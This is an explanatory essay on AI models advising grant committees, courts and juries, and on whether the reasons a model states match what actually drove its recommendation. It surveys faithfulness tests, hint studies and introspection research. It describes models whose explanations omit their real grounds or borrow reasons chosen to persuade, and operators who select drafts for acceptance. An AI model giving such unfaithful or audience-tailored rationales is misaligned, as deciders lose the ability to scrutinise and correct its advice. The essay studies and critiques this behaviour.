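# When an AI advisor's stated reasons are chosen to persuade a group

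## AI advice to committees and juries, and the question about its reasons

Committees, funding bodies and courts have begun to take advice from AI models. Here, an advisor is an AI model that recommends a decision, and the deciders are the people who keep the power to make it. Advisors usually also give reasons for their recommendations. Researchers have long measured whether AI models' recommendations are accurate, and have more recently begun to study whether the reasons a model states are the ones that led to its recommendation. The answer may depend on whether somebody shaped those reasons to win the deciders' agreement.

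Suppose a five-member grants committee decides by majority, and an AI model reads the applications and recommends one for funding. The recommendation rests mostly on the applicant's record of past grants. The model would have advised rejecting the same proposal from someone without that record. Three of the members dislike this criterion because they think it rewards people for having won money before, and the project needs at least one of their votes. The advice the committee receives leaves out the past grants and praises the novelty of the method.

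An advisor's rationale is the set of reasons it states for its recommendation. Its grounds are the features of the case and the considerations that actually produced the recommendation. A rationale is faithful if it correctly reports the grounds, and plausible if its readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The grants committee has received a rationale that is plausible but unfaithful, and it cannot tell this from the text.

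The project may well still deserve the money, and a past record may even be a good guide to which projects succeed. Committees can seldom check the recommendation against a correct answer, because grant funding has none. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) measured how far experts agreed about 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. Individual reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.24 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The scores of funding panel members, who had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, correlated at 0.38.

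Checking each stated fact does not help either. The method may be as new as stated, and a member who verified every sentence would find no error. Reasons can fail even this simpler test when people agree with the verdict. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports an audit at the programme, which selects and supports social ventures. Staff agreed with 70 of 80 pass-or-fail decisions by an AI screening tool, but where both the staff and the tool had rejected an application, the staff judged at least one of the tool's selected reasons wrong 53% of the time. The staff compared those reasons with the applications but could not see what had led the tool to its verdict, so even a reason they accepted may have played no part in it.

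A committee has reason to care what led the model to its recommendation, even when the stated reason is a good one. This matters less if the committee has time to weigh the whole case itself, since it can then judge the argument on its merits, whoever made it and for whatever motive. But committees take advice largely because they lack that time. A member who reads "fund this, the method is new" trusts both that the method is new and that the advisor has weighed its novelty against the proposal's weaknesses and found it sufficient. In the example, the advice rests on no such weighing. The three members who object to past grants as a criterion also have no chance to object, because they do not know it was used.

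### How a model produces a recommendation and its reasons

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, then adding it to that text. When the model advises a committee, the text includes the application, the committee's instructions and whatever the model has already written. The model produces both its recommendation and its rationale through this same process.

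Whether the model gives its verdict or its reasons first makes some difference, but neither order guarantees that the stated reasons match the actual grounds for the verdict. If the model writes "fund" first, the rationale continues a text that already contains the verdict, and a natural continuation supports it. If the reasons come first, they can influence the verdict, but so can everything else in the application, including the list of past grants, even if the model hasn't mentioned it.

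Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. In this intermediate text, the model may list criteria, try out a conclusion and revise it. Depending on the product, deciders see the whole trace, a summary, or only the final answer. In the grants example, the trace might discuss the past grants at length while the final rationale omits them, and a committee with access to both could spot the difference. A trace that never mentions the past grants would not show that they had no effect, because a feature of the input can affect the model's calculations without appearing in its text. Researchers therefore test faithfulness in other ways, such as changing one feature of a case to see whether the recommendation changes.

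A model that has only learned to predict text makes an unreliable advisor, so developers train it further, in part on human judgements. Typically a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores outputs in place of a human judge. In the standard method the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the difference between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

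P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 2-point lead for A means about 88% of raters should choose A. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use rewards that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. Advice to a grants committee cannot be checked this way, so the reward has to depend on someone's opinion of the advice. A rater who sees only the finished text can judge whether the rationale is plausible but has no direct way to tell whether it is faithful.

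Best-of-N selection needs no further training of the advisor. The operator samples N answers, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the grants advisor recommends funding in every draft, but defends the recommendation by the novelty of the method in one draft in twenty and cites the past grants in the rest. If the operator scores drafts by how likely this committee is to agree, and a draft about novelty always scores highest, the committee will read about novelty whenever at least one of the N drafts mentions it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 56% with 16 drafts and 96% with 64. With 64 drafts, the committee would almost always read about novelty, although the model seldom wrote about it and the recommendation never varied. The committee couldn't detect this from the one draft it sees.

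Plain prompting is the method that takes the least effort. An operator can tell the model who sits on the committee and what each member cares about, and ask for a case that they will accept. Instructions can also affect the recommendation itself. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) lists 17 roles that designers give to language models in human decisions, based on 113 papers, and tests different roles on real clinical diagnostic cases. The choice of role could change both the model's outputs and the decisions. An operator who asks for advocacy rather than a second opinion may therefore get a different recommendation as well as different reasons.

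Optimizing for acceptance means training or prompting a model to give reasons that the deciders are likely to agree with, or selecting its reasons on that basis. People can do this without intending to deceive anyone. A company does it when it keeps the version of its product whose advice customers follow most often, and a committee secretary does it when asking the model to "make this more convincing for the panel".

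### Committees that minute their reasons, and juries that give none

The five-member committee is simpler than most real ones. In the British procedure that Thelwall and colleagues describe, outside experts first score each application from 1 to 6. Panel members read those reviews and give provisional scores from 0 to 10. The panel then meets to discuss the applications and agree a final score for each, which fixes the ranking, without knowing how many the budget will fund. An advisor could contribute at any of these stages, and a rationale introduced early passes through several people before anyone decides.

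Committees of this kind commonly record their reasons in minutes, send feedback to applicants and may have to defend a decision on appeal. An advisor's rationale is convenient for all of these purposes. If the secretary of the grants committee copies the paragraph about novelty into the minutes, it becomes the official reason for the award. The paragraph may accurately describe the members' reasons, since some of them did vote for the project because the method was new, but it is wrong about why the advisor recommended this application and not another. A year later, an applicant with an equally new method and no past grants might be rejected, read the earlier minutes and ask what the difference was. Nobody on the committee could tell her, though the written record would at least give her something to compare her own case with.

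A jury usually leaves no such record. In common-law countries, jurors deliberate in private and return a verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty" without explaining it. Spanish law, however, requires juries to give brief reasons, and American judges in civil cases can ask a jury to answer specific questions of fact. An ordinary verdict would record no reasons, false or otherwise, even if an advisor's rationale had swayed the jurors, so an appeal court could not see which considerations they had taken from the advisor. The only evidence of the advice would be the advisor's text, if the court had kept it.

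Like committees and unlike juries, judges generally have to give reasons for their judgments, and European human rights law treats a reasoned judgment as part of a fair trial. Several judges sitting together are in effect a small committee that publishes its reasons.

### Where groups already take advice from AI

Research funders are among the organisations trying AI in group decisions, mostly before a panel meets. Thelwall and colleagues report that the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses language models to pick out applications that are unlikely to succeed. A person quickly checks the model's advice before an application is rejected, and can overrule it.

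In a British case from the autumn of 2026, an AI tool went beyond advising and rejected grant applications itself. CRANE, a research network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used the tool to cut half of the applications to a cybersecurity call before any human had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days after that report, following a backlash from academics, the network promised to look at all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

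The funder's own plans are more cautious. UKRI describes a trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made, and it promises to keep human judgement central. It has also paid for research into roles closer to that of the grants advisor. *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, an announcement from the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute, lists four roles to be tested in simulated panels: sorting out weak proposals, serving as a third reviewer, summarising the other reviewers' opinions, and scoring single criteria such as originality. The third reviewer and the summariser would both write text for a panel that still has to decide.

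In early tests by Thelwall and colleagues, scores from the best of six models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and at 0.17 with those of the panel members. The models were small and medium-sized so that they could run inside a secure environment, and they worked from only two sections of each application, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The study compared only rankings, so it doesn't address the question about reasons.

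The clearest example from the courts is the Michigan Supreme Court, where seven justices decide cases together. Learned Hand (2025), a start-up that builds AI tools for judges, announced in August 2025 that the court had contracted for its system, which helps court staff with legal analysis, drafting and review. The advice therefore reaches the justices through people who can rewrite it. According to the company, the tool shows each claim beside the legal authority for it so that staff attorneys can verify it. This helps them check that a citation is real and supports the claim, a well-known weakness of AI in legal work, but it cannot show whether the cited authority influenced the tool's conclusion.

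Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that the same company's tool is also in use in trial courts in ten states, by the company's count, and that the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot in March 2026. It is less clear how often judges rely on AI for the decision itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a random sample of 502 American federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and the most common purpose was legal research. Only six respondents were judges on the courts of appeals, who normally decide in panels of three, so the survey is mostly about judges who decide alone.

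In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a 2026 experiment with 414 people, groups had to choose the best candidate when not every member knew all of that candidate's strengths. A language model facilitated the whole discussion in some groups, helped members individually in others, and was absent from the rest. The group facilitator was best at bringing out information about the right candidate, while individual help was better at turning the little that a group knew into the right choice. A facilitator has a different job from an advisor, which recommends an answer and argues for it.

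Advice from an AI model to a real jury remains hypothetical. Courts ordinarily tell jurors to decide on the evidence presented at trial and to do no research of their own, which would rule out asking a chatbot. The closest example so far is a mock trial that the University of North Carolina's law school staged in October 2025, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury rather than advising human jurors. The trial was set in an imagined legal system of 2036. The three systems deliberated with one another and unanimously acquitted a Black teenager of robbery, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). In the real juvenile case on which the script was based, a judge had found the defendant guilty.

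## What counts as a model's actual grounds, and how stated reasons are tested against them

In the grants example, we assumed that the recommendation rested on past grants. With a real model, researchers have to find this out, so they need a definition of grounds that they can test by experiment. The usual definition is causal, and counts a feature of a case as a ground to the degree that changing it alone changes the recommendation. If the advisor recommends a proposal in 90% of runs when the application lists past grants and in 30% when it doesn't, the list is a strong ground. If a new title moves the figure from 90% to 89%, the title is hardly a ground. Changing one feature and checking whether the recommendation changes is called a counterfactual test.

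The result depends on what replaces the feature. The recommendation may stay the same when one famous university is swapped for another but change when the replacement is obscure, so a careful test tries several replacements. It also needs many runs of each version, because a model's answers usually vary between runs.

A ground does not have to be a good reason. A spelling mistake or the order of the applications in the file can be a ground. Some grounds do not appear in the application at all, such as a habit the model learned in training of declining to compare people from different social groups. Nobody can delete such a habit from the input, but changing the application may switch it on or off.

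### The computation, the trace and the rationale

A model's internal computation, the arithmetic behind each token it predicts, can differ from its reasoning trace, and the trace can differ from the final rationale. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds usefulness as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is useful if it helps its readers reach their goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

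*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how often a model's trace and answer differ in whether they mention a misleading hint. The study gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download and that write a trace) multiple-choice exam questions with a hint attached, such as a note that a professor favours option B. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the trace and the answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

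The 55.4% probably overstates the problem for an advisor. When Young read about 60 cases closely, the most common pattern among the models with the widest gaps was a single-letter answer. Such an answer doesn't mention the hint because it gives no reasons at all, whereas an advisor has to give reasons. A rarer pattern is more worrying. On a question about diabetic patients and catheters, the trace of the model DeepSeek-R1 contained a medical argument for option B. The hint favoured D, and the final answer defended D with a mechanism involving diluted urine that was not in the trace. Someone who read only the answer would have taken this explanation for the model's reasoning.

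The 11.8% illustrates that a trace is a second piece of generated text, not a readout of the computation. In some of those cases, the model may have paraphrased the hint in words that a keyword search missed. In the others, the hint apparently changed the answer, but nothing the model wrote mentioned it.

### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

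Their method extends this to every concept in a question. First, a second language model lists the concepts, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and suggests other values for each. It then writes counterfactual versions of the question, each of which alters or removes one concept and keeps the rest. The model under test answers the original and every altered version 50 times. From these answers the researchers estimate each concept's causal effect (CE), the average distance between the answer probabilities before and after the change:

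CE(x, C) = average over c′ of Σ_y P(y | x, c′) · ln[P(y | x, c′) / P(y | x)]

Here x is the original question, C the concept, c′ an alternative value and y a possible answer. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the change doesn't alter the probabilities and grows as the probabilities before and after the change differ more.

Finally, the second model reads the explanations for both the original and altered questions and records how often they imply that the concept influenced the answer, which is the explanation-implied effect. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in a question. A score of 1 means the explanations credit a concept more often the more it influences the answer. A negative score means they tend to credit the less influential concepts more often.

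Suppose a grants advisor recommends funding an application in 80% of runs. The invented figures below show what happens when one feature changes at a time.

| Change to the application | Runs that recommend funding | Causal effect | Explanations that mention the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous university becomes a little-known one | 40% | 0.38 | 0% |
| New method becomes an established one | 70% | 0.03 | 95% |
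| Moderate budget becomes a large one | 75% | 0.01 | 30% |

The university's effect is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38, and the correlation between the last two columns is −0.71. The committee would almost always read about the new method and never about the university. The reason it reads has some basis, since novelty does have a small effect.

A high score would not guarantee that the committee hears about the university, because correlation does not depend on scale. If 4% of explanations mentioned the university, and the other features came up in proportion to their much smaller effects, the score would be 1, even though 96% of explanations would leave out what had mattered most.

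Matton and colleagues tried the method on 30 ambiguous questions from a test of social bias and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. On the bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The medical scores were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. All three models are now old. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide and overlap, so the ranking of the models means little and the individual cases are more informative.

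One bias question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One of them asked for help with the measurements, and the models were asked who was incompetent. All three models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had evidently triggered a trained caution about stereotypes. Most people would approve of that caution, but it was a ground for the GPT models' answers that their explanations left out.

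One medical question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. The explanations would not seem odd to a doctor, since nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, but those details each had an effect of 0.10 or less.

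The method relies on a language model to edit one concept without changing anything else, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge errors in the edits and problems with correlated concepts. Real applications contain many correlated concepts. If the edit removes the university's name, the city, laboratory and co-authors may still reveal it, in which case the test will underestimate the university's effect.

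### Supplying the fact that a rejected candidate lacked

Committees also have to explain rejections, often by saying that "the application does not include X". Rastogi tested this kind of reason more directly in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) by adding X to the application and asking the model again.

The test used factual questions with several candidate answers, each with a short profile. In one, the model had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile stating that the director died in 2010. The sentence was not true of this film, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. When asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the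 Wall* and cited the new sentence.

Any added sentence might have had this effect, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile (here, one about a season of Chilean football). Rastogi then put each of the two sentences in the profile of a third candidate that the model had never mentioned. In a further run with no edits, the model repeated its original choice.

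In one part of the largest experiment, three models answered 387 items with four candidates each. In 25 items, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate and the irrelevant sentence did not. In 7 items, the reverse happened. The odds ratio is therefore 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. It remained significant after Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold because making twelve comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. The result also held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models.

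Most of the other comparisons that bear on content did not pass:

- The comparison that the experiment was designed around, between the same two kinds of sentence at the unmentioned candidate, failed correction (p = 0.24).
- With six candidates instead of four, the effect at the rejected candidate failed (p = 0.15). The effect at the unmentioned candidate passed, but only because of one model.
- With a second set of three models, neither effect passed, though this part was small enough to have missed a real one.

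The most secure result was that, with six candidates, the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than when it was in the unmentioned one's (p = 0.0008). One likely explanation is that the candidate a model explicitly rejects is usually its second choice, so a small change to that profile can change the outcome. An applicant who wins after supplying a missing letter of support could therefore be wrong to conclude that the missing letter had been the obstacle, because almost any addition to the file might have had the same effect.

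The control sentence only partly solves this problem, because the sentences with the missing fact also fitted the profiles more smoothly than the irrelevant ones. Among the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that the cause of the original decision is still unknown. The finding is some evidence that stated reasons for rejection can sometimes matter in small models. The two sentences had the same outcome in nearly 350 items, but that doesn't refute the stated reason, because the winning candidate may also have been ahead on other points.

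In about 32% of the model's specific rejections, the profile contained the information cited as missing. A committee could catch this kind of error by checking the application.

### Hints that models follow and do not mention

Counterfactual tests on natural features take a lot of work, and a model's full computation may be too complex for anyone to establish its true grounds. Chua and Evans (2025) give this reason in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* for using a simpler approach, in which the researcher supplies a ground by adding a hint to the prompt. If a model answers B without the hint and C with a hint for C, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful reasoning trace should cite it.

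In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young tested six kinds of hint on the same 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a different scoring method.

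Models were least likely to acknowledge the kinds of hint that a committee's advisor could easily encounter. When the prompt said that the model had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation, only 35.5% of the affected traces acknowledged this as a reason. The figure was 53.9% for a professor's opinion. An advisor is in much the same position when its input includes last year's recommendation, or an email showing which project the chair prefers. Hints that involved breaking rules, such as a leaked answer key, were acknowledged more often, at close to 80%.

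These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the scoring. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 traces and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. For the professor hints, one method counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and another 53.9%. The first mostly checked for any mention of the professor, and the second for signs that the answer depended on the professor's view. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by another. The difference between mention and dependence matters considerably to a committee, which would take "The chair supports this project" as background information but would probably dispute "I recommend this project because the chair supports it."

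Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole approach, arguing that any explanation in words has to compress an enormous computation, so a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their own tests on three small models, the hint method flagged at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. They then put the flagged traces through other tests, including replacing the trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed and making the model unlearn the content of single steps. For one of the models, the unlearning test identified a step that mattered to the answer in at least half of the flagged traces it could assess.

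This defence establishes that the text contributed to the answer, but not that it named the other influences, and the part that compression removed may be what a committee most needs to know. Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would acknowledge a professor's hint was close to 90%. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in the formatting. A committee normally reads one rationale, and somebody may have chosen it.

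### Whether a model's reasons help others predict it

The case for self-explanations has improved since these tests began. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If an advisor says it recommends a project because the method is new, a member who believes this should expect the advisor to favour somebody else's project with an equally new method.

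In their experiments a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains the answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

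NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. An explanation that misleads the predictor gives a negative NSG. The similar cases came from real datasets, which avoids the stilted edits a language model can produce.

The test covered 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The NSG was positive for every model, ranging from 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with human participants as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too. So self-explanations do carry information about how models decide, though the hint studies alone might suggest otherwise.

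Mayne and colleagues tested how much of this information comes from self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanation and 31.7% with another model's. This is evidence that a model has some information about itself that other models lack, but other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

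The average also includes explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong guess, about 5% to 15% of the total depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. The NSG was lowest on moral dilemmas of this kind, at 6%, and highest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%. Many committee decisions depend on contested values, so the lower figure may be the better guide to them.

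The models in these experiments also had no clear incentive to misreport. Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results would apply to models that have such an incentive, and an advisor whose developers rewarded it for winning agreement might have one.

Predicting a model is also different from being led to agree with it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models after removing any explicit statement of its answer. On medical calculations, this raised the models' rate of agreement from 25% to 66%, and they sometimes agreed on wrong answers. In a survey of 15 researchers, the reasoning that produced more agreement also tended to get better ratings. An explanation can therefore produce agreement and get good ratings whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

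### Why no test settles the matter

If the tests all measured the same quality imperfectly, a model that improved on one should improve on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* by training three small models to do better on one test at a time. Among four tests that damage or reword the trace, training on one improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, which is more than chance would give but still leaves a third with no improvement. Training on the unlearning test improved other scores more reliably. A developer's report that a model's reasons are faithful by one test is therefore little evidence of how the model would do on the others.

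Grounds can also combine in ways that changing one feature at a time will miss. Suppose an applicant has both a famous university and a list of past grants, and either is enough for a recommendation. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the usual test counts neither as a ground, even though the advisor would no longer recommend the applicant if both were removed. Mayne and colleagues criticise single-change tests for a similar reason, and their own cases differ in up to two features. But an application with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the advisor has to be run many times on each.

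At the other extreme, a recommendation may result from hundreds of small influences, too many to list in any rationale that a committee would read. Zaman and Srivastava's point about compression is strong in such cases, but much weaker when a single feature, like the university in the table, accounts for most of the effect.

The remaining difficulty is whether a model can know its own grounds. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour showed signs of having information that its behaviour alone does not reveal. In another, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical were no closer to the probabilities it assigned than other models' judgements were.

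Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined some of the best-known positive results on introspection. In one line of work, models had successfully predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well, so the task could be done without access to that activity. In another experiment, Claude models had sometimes detected when a researcher directly altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues repeated it on four open models and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards an unusual state. The models often reported tampering in those trials too. They seemed to detect that something was unusual without being able to identify what it was.

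The same paper describes a more encouraging experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to weigh the features of a choice in randomly generated proportions and then asked them what the weights were. The models answered fairly accurately, but they may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing the decision as they made it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports alone often cannot distinguish these two possibilities, and that researchers also need evidence from inside the model that the report and the behaviour share a cause.

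People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. The survey cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices. In a later study that Rastogi cites, researchers handed people a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest explained a choice they had never made. A committee member who has to say why she voted for a project may have no better access to her actual grounds than the advisor has to its own. But her colleagues could, with some effort, rerun the advisor with a different university on the form, which they cannot do with her vote. If a model lacks access to its own grounds, telling it to be honest about them will produce at best a sincere guess, and the reruns will be better evidence than anything it writes.

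## When fitting reasons to an audience misleads it

Advisors of all kinds fit their reasons to their audience. A doctor describes the same operation one way to a colleague and another way to a frightened patient, and the patient has no reason to complain if both descriptions are true and hers includes what she needs to know. An AI advisor that rewords its reasons for a grants committee may be doing something just as harmless. Rewording becomes a problem when it leaves members with a false belief that matters to their vote.

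"Fund this project because its method is new" can mean that the novelty counts in favour of funding, or that the novelty led the advisor to recommend it. "I recommend this project because its method is new" clearly has the second meaning. Most readers will also infer that meaning from "Fund this project. Its method is new", although it isn't stated, since people who give advice normally give the reasons that persuaded them.

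Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading. A liar asserts something she believes to be false, while someone who misleads gets a listener to believe a falsehood without asserting it, often by saying something true. In a standard example, the pursuers of Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, meet him on a river, don't recognise him, and ask where Athanasius is. He answers that Athanasius is not far away, and they hurry on. Some philosophers think misleading is the lesser wrong, because the listener draws the false conclusion herself and could have asked another question. That excuse is weak when the listener is a committee, because it receives a finished document and has no reason to suspect that it should ask anything more.

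Lying also requires a belief, and philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. An operator who selects a model's drafts certainly has them. A misleading rationale does the committee the same harm in either case, so it makes sense to judge a rationale by what its readers end up believing.

### Six versions of the grants advice

In the original example, the recommendation was based on past grants, and the novelty of the method made no difference. The most innocent change is to put the real reason in plainer words, such as "because she has won grants like this before". Members will correctly believe that past grants led to the recommendation, and the three who dislike that criterion can object to it. A vaguer wording can mislead them even if it is true. If the advisor says "because she has a strong track record", some members will think of her publications, and the three objectors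 may not notice that the advisor has used the criterion they reject. The advisor can test a rewording by checking whether someone who objects to the real reason would still recognise it.

Now suppose that the budget mattered too. The advisor recommends the project in 90% of runs, in 80% if the budget doubles, and in only 30% without the past grants. It writes "because the budget is modest" and leaves out the grants. The sentence is true, since the budget had some influence, but members will usually take a single reason after "because" to be the main one, which here it is not. Every readable rationale leaves something out, so whether it misleads members depends on how the advisor chooses what to keep. If the advisor keeps its most influential grounds, members get a rough but correct picture. If it keeps the grounds least likely to meet resistance, it drops the contested ones first, and those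 are the ones the committee most needs to discuss.

The original advice, "because the method is new", gives a borrowed reason, which is one that the audience accepts but that played no part in the advisor's recommendation. Members will wrongly believe that the method's novelty led to the recommendation, even though everything they have read about the project is true.

The advisor could instead argue from the members' own premises and say so. Suppose the three objectors think the fund exists to back untried methods. The advice might read: "I recommend this project for other reasons, but if you think the fund exists to back untried methods, you also have a reason to support it, because no other applicant proposes one." Here "because" connects the members' premise to a conclusion they can check for themselves. They will correctly believe that their own principle favours the project and that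 the advisor recommended it for other reasons. They can also ask what those reasons were, and they may object to them.

If the advisor removes the label, the advice becomes "Fund this project, because the fund exists to back untried methods and no other applicant proposes one." Members will now wrongly believe that the advisor applies their standard, though it might tell another committee that funds exist to back proven methods. This false belief has wider effects than the one about novelty, because members are mistaken about what the advisor values and may count its advice as independent support for their own outlook.

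Finally, the advisor might write "because two other laboratories have reproduced the pilot results" when nothing in the application or any other available evidence mentions this. This fabrication misleads even a member who does not care what moved the advisor, because it gives her an unsupported belief about the project. The rationale could still be faithful to the model's reasoning if the model misread the application and the imagined replication tipped its recommendation. A fabrication is easier to catch than a borrowed reason, since a member can look for the replication in the file. How often models fabricate depends partly on how developers train them.

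### The case for borrowed reasons

The main argument that borrowed reasons are acceptable relies on a distinction philosophers draw between motivating reasons, which are what moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which are what counts in favour of the act. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author only wanted to impress somebody. Similarly, if the method is new and novelty is a good reason to fund research, then the committee has a good reason to fund this project, whatever moved the advisor.

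Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and notify him. His wish to find out explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk. Conversely, suppose a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in an American statute include wetlands. Her interpretation may be persuasive because of the statute's purpose and the history of navigation, and her private wish to protect wetlands makes it neither better nor worse.

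According to Babic and colleagues, people should treat AI the way an appeal judge treats a trial judge. She reviews the reasons he gave, even if she suspects that his years as a prosecutor had more to do with the result. They argue that a complex model's motivating reasons are out of reach, and that the popular tools meant to reveal them only fit a simpler model to one decision after the fact. People can reasonably ask instead for a justification, meaning a good account of why the decision is right. If the model is also reliable, they can trust it without understanding it, much as they trust paracetamol, whose workings are still not fully understood.

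A reason that an advisor finds after reaching its recommendation can be a better guide to the merits than an accurate report of its original grounds. Models often rely on proxies, features that tend to accompany what matters. For example, an advisor may favour applicants from a famous university because they tend to have better equipment. If a particular applicant does have excellent equipment, reading about it is more useful to a committee than reading only about the university's name.

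But Babic and colleagues' argument is not enough to defend the grants advisor. They object that explanation tools are presented as giving motivating reasons but don't give them, and that people become disillusioned when they find out. "I recommend this project because its method is new" has the same fault, since it presents novelty as the advisor's motivating reason when it wasn't. Their argument would allow an advisor to offer "a case for funding this project", so long as nobody presented that case as an account of how the advisor reached its view. They add in a footnote that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads.

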